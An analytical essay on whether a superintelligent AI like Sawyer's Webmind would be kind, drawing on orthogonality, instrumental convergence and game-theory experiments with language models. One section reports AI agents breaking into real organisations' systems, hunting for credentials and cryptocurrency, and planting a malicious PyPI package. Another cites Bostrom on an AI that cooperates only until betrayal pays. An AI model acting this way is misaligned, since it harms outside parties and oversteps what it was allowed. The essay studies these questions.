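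Instrumental convergence could even help a kind AI stay kind. If Webmind cares about human happiness, it has a reason to keep caring, because it would do less for us if it stopped. But in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that starts with some kindness might lose it as it becomes more intelligent and changes in other ways.

The thesis also makes Sawyer's two arguments easier to reconcile. A mind with almost any goal has some reason to survive and have resources, so Webmind could gain from cooperating with people even if it has no evolved drives. But it would have this reason to cooperate only while doing so served its goals. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperated only to calculate more digits of pi would turn on humanity at once if it expected to get more digits that way.

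He also describes how self-interest could lead to something more dependable. If others won't deal with an agent because they don't trust it, the agent might gain by changing its goals so that it values keeping promises for its own sake, and by letting others verify the change. Webmind could try this with Colonel Hume. It still wouldn't be benevolent, but it would keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it. To verify the change, though, Hume would need some way to read Webmind's goals, and Sawyer himself complained in 2025 that people can't audit neural networks.

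### Whether reason leads to morality

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become good by thinking clearly. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an online FAQ, attributes this view to some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths and think such a mind would discover them and live by them.

Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral truths. He can therefore accept that such truths exist, and even that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at making plans.

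Bostrom's reply works because he defines intelligence narrowly, but Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in a 2021 paper in *Ratio* that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses two notions of intelligence. The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. A generally intelligent being could presumably also ask whether its goals were worth pursuing. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

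This criticism exposes a gap in the argument, but a defender could try to close it. Deceiving people, making money and designing weapons are all means to ends, so an AI with enough instrumental intelligence might be able to take control without any other kind. The criticism also gives Sawyer little support, because even a superintelligence that questioned its goals might not settle on ones that were good for us.

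The FAQ also summarises an argument by the philosopher Steve Petersen. An AI's goals need some continuity over time, but complex goals are never fully specified. An AI that understands its human creators might therefore come to see them as earlier versions of itself, and try to further their goals. This argument would apply better to an AI that people built than to Webmind, which has no creators.

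David Pearce bases his argument on consciousness. What he calls full-spectrum superintelligence would be good at solving problems and would also understand what other beings' experiences are like. He thinks that if it fully understood someone else's agony from the inside, it would have as much reason to end that agony as its own. In his view, a mind that turned people into paperclips would lack important knowledge of what those people experience.

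Understanding pain may not be enough to produce concern for those who feel it, since a skilled torturer understands pain quite well. Pearce could answer that the torturer's understanding is incomplete, but he would then have to show that complete understanding always produces concern, without defining "complete" to include concern.

Pearce's view in any case counts against an AI like Webmind. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he describes digital computers as "zombies" that have made no progress at all towards consciousness, and he hopes that our genetically enhanced descendants will become superintelligent instead. He agrees with Sawyer that natural selection made humans violent, and concludes that we should change human nature, which he considers a bigger threat than rogue software.

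### Minds trained on human text

Developers train today's AI models to predict human text, then train them further on objectives the developers choose. This makes the models different from Webmind, which emerged spontaneously, and from animals, whose ancestors competed to reproduce for millions of generations. The models can learn both aggression and kindness from what people have written.

To some extent the same is true of Webmind, which learns by reading everything on the Web. Its concern for human happiness could have come from the Web or from Caitlin. This seems to explain its kindness better than its lack of a Darwinian past does, but Webmind could have picked up a desire for revenge the same way.

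Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that models acquire our values in this way. They argue that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. This is a good reason not to take a model's friendliness at face value, but it doesn't show that the friendliness is only an imitation.

Natural selection might also act on AIs directly. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AIs, because AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development is more like domesticating animals, where breeders can select for docility. They accept that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous. Webmind has no breeder, but there is only one Webmind, so it has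 no competitors to be selected over.

An AI can also do harm without any sign of malice. This happened in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents". In each one, a Claude model was taking a test that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

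The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install software for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

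The model looked for money because money would help with its task, although nobody had given it that goal. This is a small example of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident, it stopped only if they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

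The models had test instructions to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. The models were also not completely indifferent to the harm. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, though it carried on in most of the re-runs.

Pinker had expected engineers to find such problems by testing AI before deploying it. Anthropic tested its models before release, but the tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company has since built a simulation based on the incidents, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%.

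## Whether more capable AI models cooperate more

If being more intelligent makes it easier to see that cooperation is rational, more capable AI models should cooperate more when cooperation is beneficial. Researchers have tested this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games for points.

If a capable model defects in a one-shot game, that counts against Sawyer's hope that a superintelligent AI might be truly altruistic, because an altruist would have a reason to cooperate even once. It doesn't refute his argument from self-interest, because a self-interested player would also defect. A capable model that keeps defecting in a repeated game is a problem for that argument, because cooperation there can be the self-interested choice.

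### One-shot games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

When the models played each game only once, the newer ones almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It averaged 0.72 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than the 1 point each player gets when both defect. The models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned trust or the good of the group.

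But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects under that instruction has understood the game, and its choice is weak evidence of what it would do without the instruction.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect of reasoning by comparing each of four models that answer immediately with a model from the same developer that reasons first. Each model played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times.

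| Models compared | Times the model cooperated without reasoning | Times it cooperated with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

They also had GPT-4o play a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to put their money into a pot that is doubled and split equally among them. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it first worked through fifteen steps of reasoning. This is better evidence than the table because it compares the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

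Li and Shirado compare this to a finding that people who decide quickly give more than those who stop to think, though other researchers dispute that finding. On their account, reasoning leads a model to compare its own payoffs, which are higher if it keeps the money.

Reasoning didn't make the models completely selfish, though. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give away and gets nothing back. A self-interested player would give nothing, but o1 gave away 42% on average and R1 gave 28%. Claude's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma also hardly changed with reasoning. Reasoning usually made models less generous, which is evidence against the idea that it leads to altruism, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

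### Repeated games

Models cooperate much more when they expect to meet the same player again. In the repeated version of their games, Tewolde and colleagues told the models that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. With their Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, cooperation can be in a player's own interest if that chance is at least 50%. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average across the four games rose from 7% to 59% with repetition, and the Prisoner's Dilemma average rose from 10% to 77%.

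The models mostly justified their choices by their own gain, so their behavior looks like conditional cooperation. The newer large models also earned more than GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. In one-shot games, the average payoff fell to 2% of the way to the payoff from full cooperation, but in repeated games it rose to 99%. Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs therefore needs qualifying, because selfish AIs may do best by cooperating if they have to deal with each other again.

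The models cooperated less reliably when they changed partners every round. Even when they could see a new partner's record, the average payoff was only 32% of the way to the full-cooperation payoff, and it was 23% when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. This matters for Webmind because it deals with billions of people and might never need most of them again. Contracts with enforceable payments worked best, at 80%, but a superintelligence might be able to ignore a contract.

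Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran a sharper test by varying the chance of another round. With their textbook payoffs, the threshold for cooperation is again 50%. Each main tournament began with 24 players, two copies of each of two language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Matches lasted at most 30 rounds, and successful players multiplied over five phases. The table gives the share of moves on which each model cooperated.

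| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | Not tested | 2% | Not tested | 96% |

The Gemini results match the self-interest argument's prediction. The newer model cooperated more than the older one when the match was likely to continue, and almost never when it was likely to end. Its written reasons referred to how long the match might last and what kind of opponent it faced. GPT-4o mini cooperated even when this was not to its advantage. It was eliminated by the third phase of the 75% tournament, while Gemini grew from two players to sixteen. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models were small even at the time.

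Other experiments from 2025 are less favourable to the argument. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740, because o1 contributed only about 20% of the time. But Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, only that "future interactions are uncertain", so o1 had less reason to cooperate than the models in *CoopEval*.

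In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds, giving each agent 20 tokens per round. Tokens put into a common pool grew by 60% and were split equally, so if all seven agents shared one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens a round and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. The researchers attribute the lower contributions to reasoning aimed at the agent's own payoff.

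In their results, however, the contributions of another reasoning model, o3-mini, rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest. But its average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens to 37.0, which is less than the 40 that each agent would get if nobody contributed.

Some earlier evidence also suggests that better reasoning can help AI models cooperate. In Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents shared resources such as a fishery, and most models used them up. According to a later paper by Abhilekh Borah, most of these failures happened because the models could not work out the long-term consequences.

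However, capable models can fail to cooperate for reasons other than a lack of foresight. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which agents lost nothing by helping and were all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

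### The last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in games of ten rounds. The models knew how many rounds there would be, so purely self-interested players who reasoned backwards from the last round would defect throughout. But cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%.

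A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If greater intelligence were enough to make models cooperate, cooperation should have risen in both groups.

The tenth and last round is a small test of whether a player is benevolent or only conditionally cooperative, because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. People usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round.

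Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that Claude may just not apply backward reasoning to these games. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. This resembles tit for tat played to the end, which is fairer than pure self-interest but not benevolent.

When models don't know which round is the last, the sudden drop may not appear. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers hid the length of a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the players, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end.

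### Limits of the experiments

Models may recognise these games from their training. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in training text. A model might then repeat a textbook answer that it wouldn't apply to an unfamiliar situation. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to reduce this problem by ending matches at random and pitting models against each other.

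Small changes to the prompt can also reverse the result. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Claude 4.6 wrote strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Strategies written under a prompt for a neutral attitude always cooperated with one another, while those written under a prompt for an aggressive one never did. The number of past rounds a model sees can matter too. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% of the time when it could see 80, while Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in both cases.

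The models play only for points, and nobody knows whether a model that gives up points is giving up anything it wants. The differences between developers' models also suggest that much of the cooperation comes from training, and Webmind had no developer to train it. The models tested are no longer the latest, since Anthropic, for example, has since released Claude Opus 5.

### Unequal power

The players in these games had equal power, and none could get rid of the others. Greater skill alone can produce lopsided results. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently got more out of weaker models in bargaining games.

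In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player more power under the rules. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. What they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game ends. In one version, three "peasants" can each take up to $30 a round, then a "king" sees what they took and can take everything left.

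The king has a strong reason to hold back. Players earn a third of a point for each dollar they take and a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. A king who took all $120 from an untouched pool would earn 40 points once. If nobody took anything, every player would earn 30 points a round, or 360 over the whole game.

Borah ran each version five times per model and gives the most detail on six models. With four equal players, five of the six kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. With a king, GPT-4o still did so in every run and o3 did so in two, but GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini never did. GPT-4o mini's king took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool lasted one round on average.

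The models seem to have understood the problem. In a separate test, all six chose a sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92% of the time. Borah attributes the collapses to the king's behaviour rather than to a failure of reasoning.

This king earns nothing once the pool is gone, so D from the takeover example is zero, and taking everything early is a mistake even for a completely selfish player. Webmind's dependence on people gives it the same kind of reason to cooperate, but most of these models didn't act on it. Greater capability didn't reliably help, since GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

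In the successful runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round, as a conditional cooperator would. When Borah also let the king lie to the peasants about the size of the pool, GPT-4o succeeded in three of five runs, down from all five.

Borah's king can't remove the peasants and carry on alone. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does include a game in which agents vote to remove one another, but they all have equal votes, and the group wins only if it removes enough of them. Because the game requires removals, it can't show whether a strong player would choose to remove others.

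A closer test of Sawyer's case would let one strong player try to remove the others, at some risk of failure, and keep earning points without them. Researchers would need to disguise the game, avoid telling the model to maximise its own score, and vary how much it could earn alone. A purely self-interested model should try to remove the others once it could earn enough alone, but a benevolent one might still refuse.
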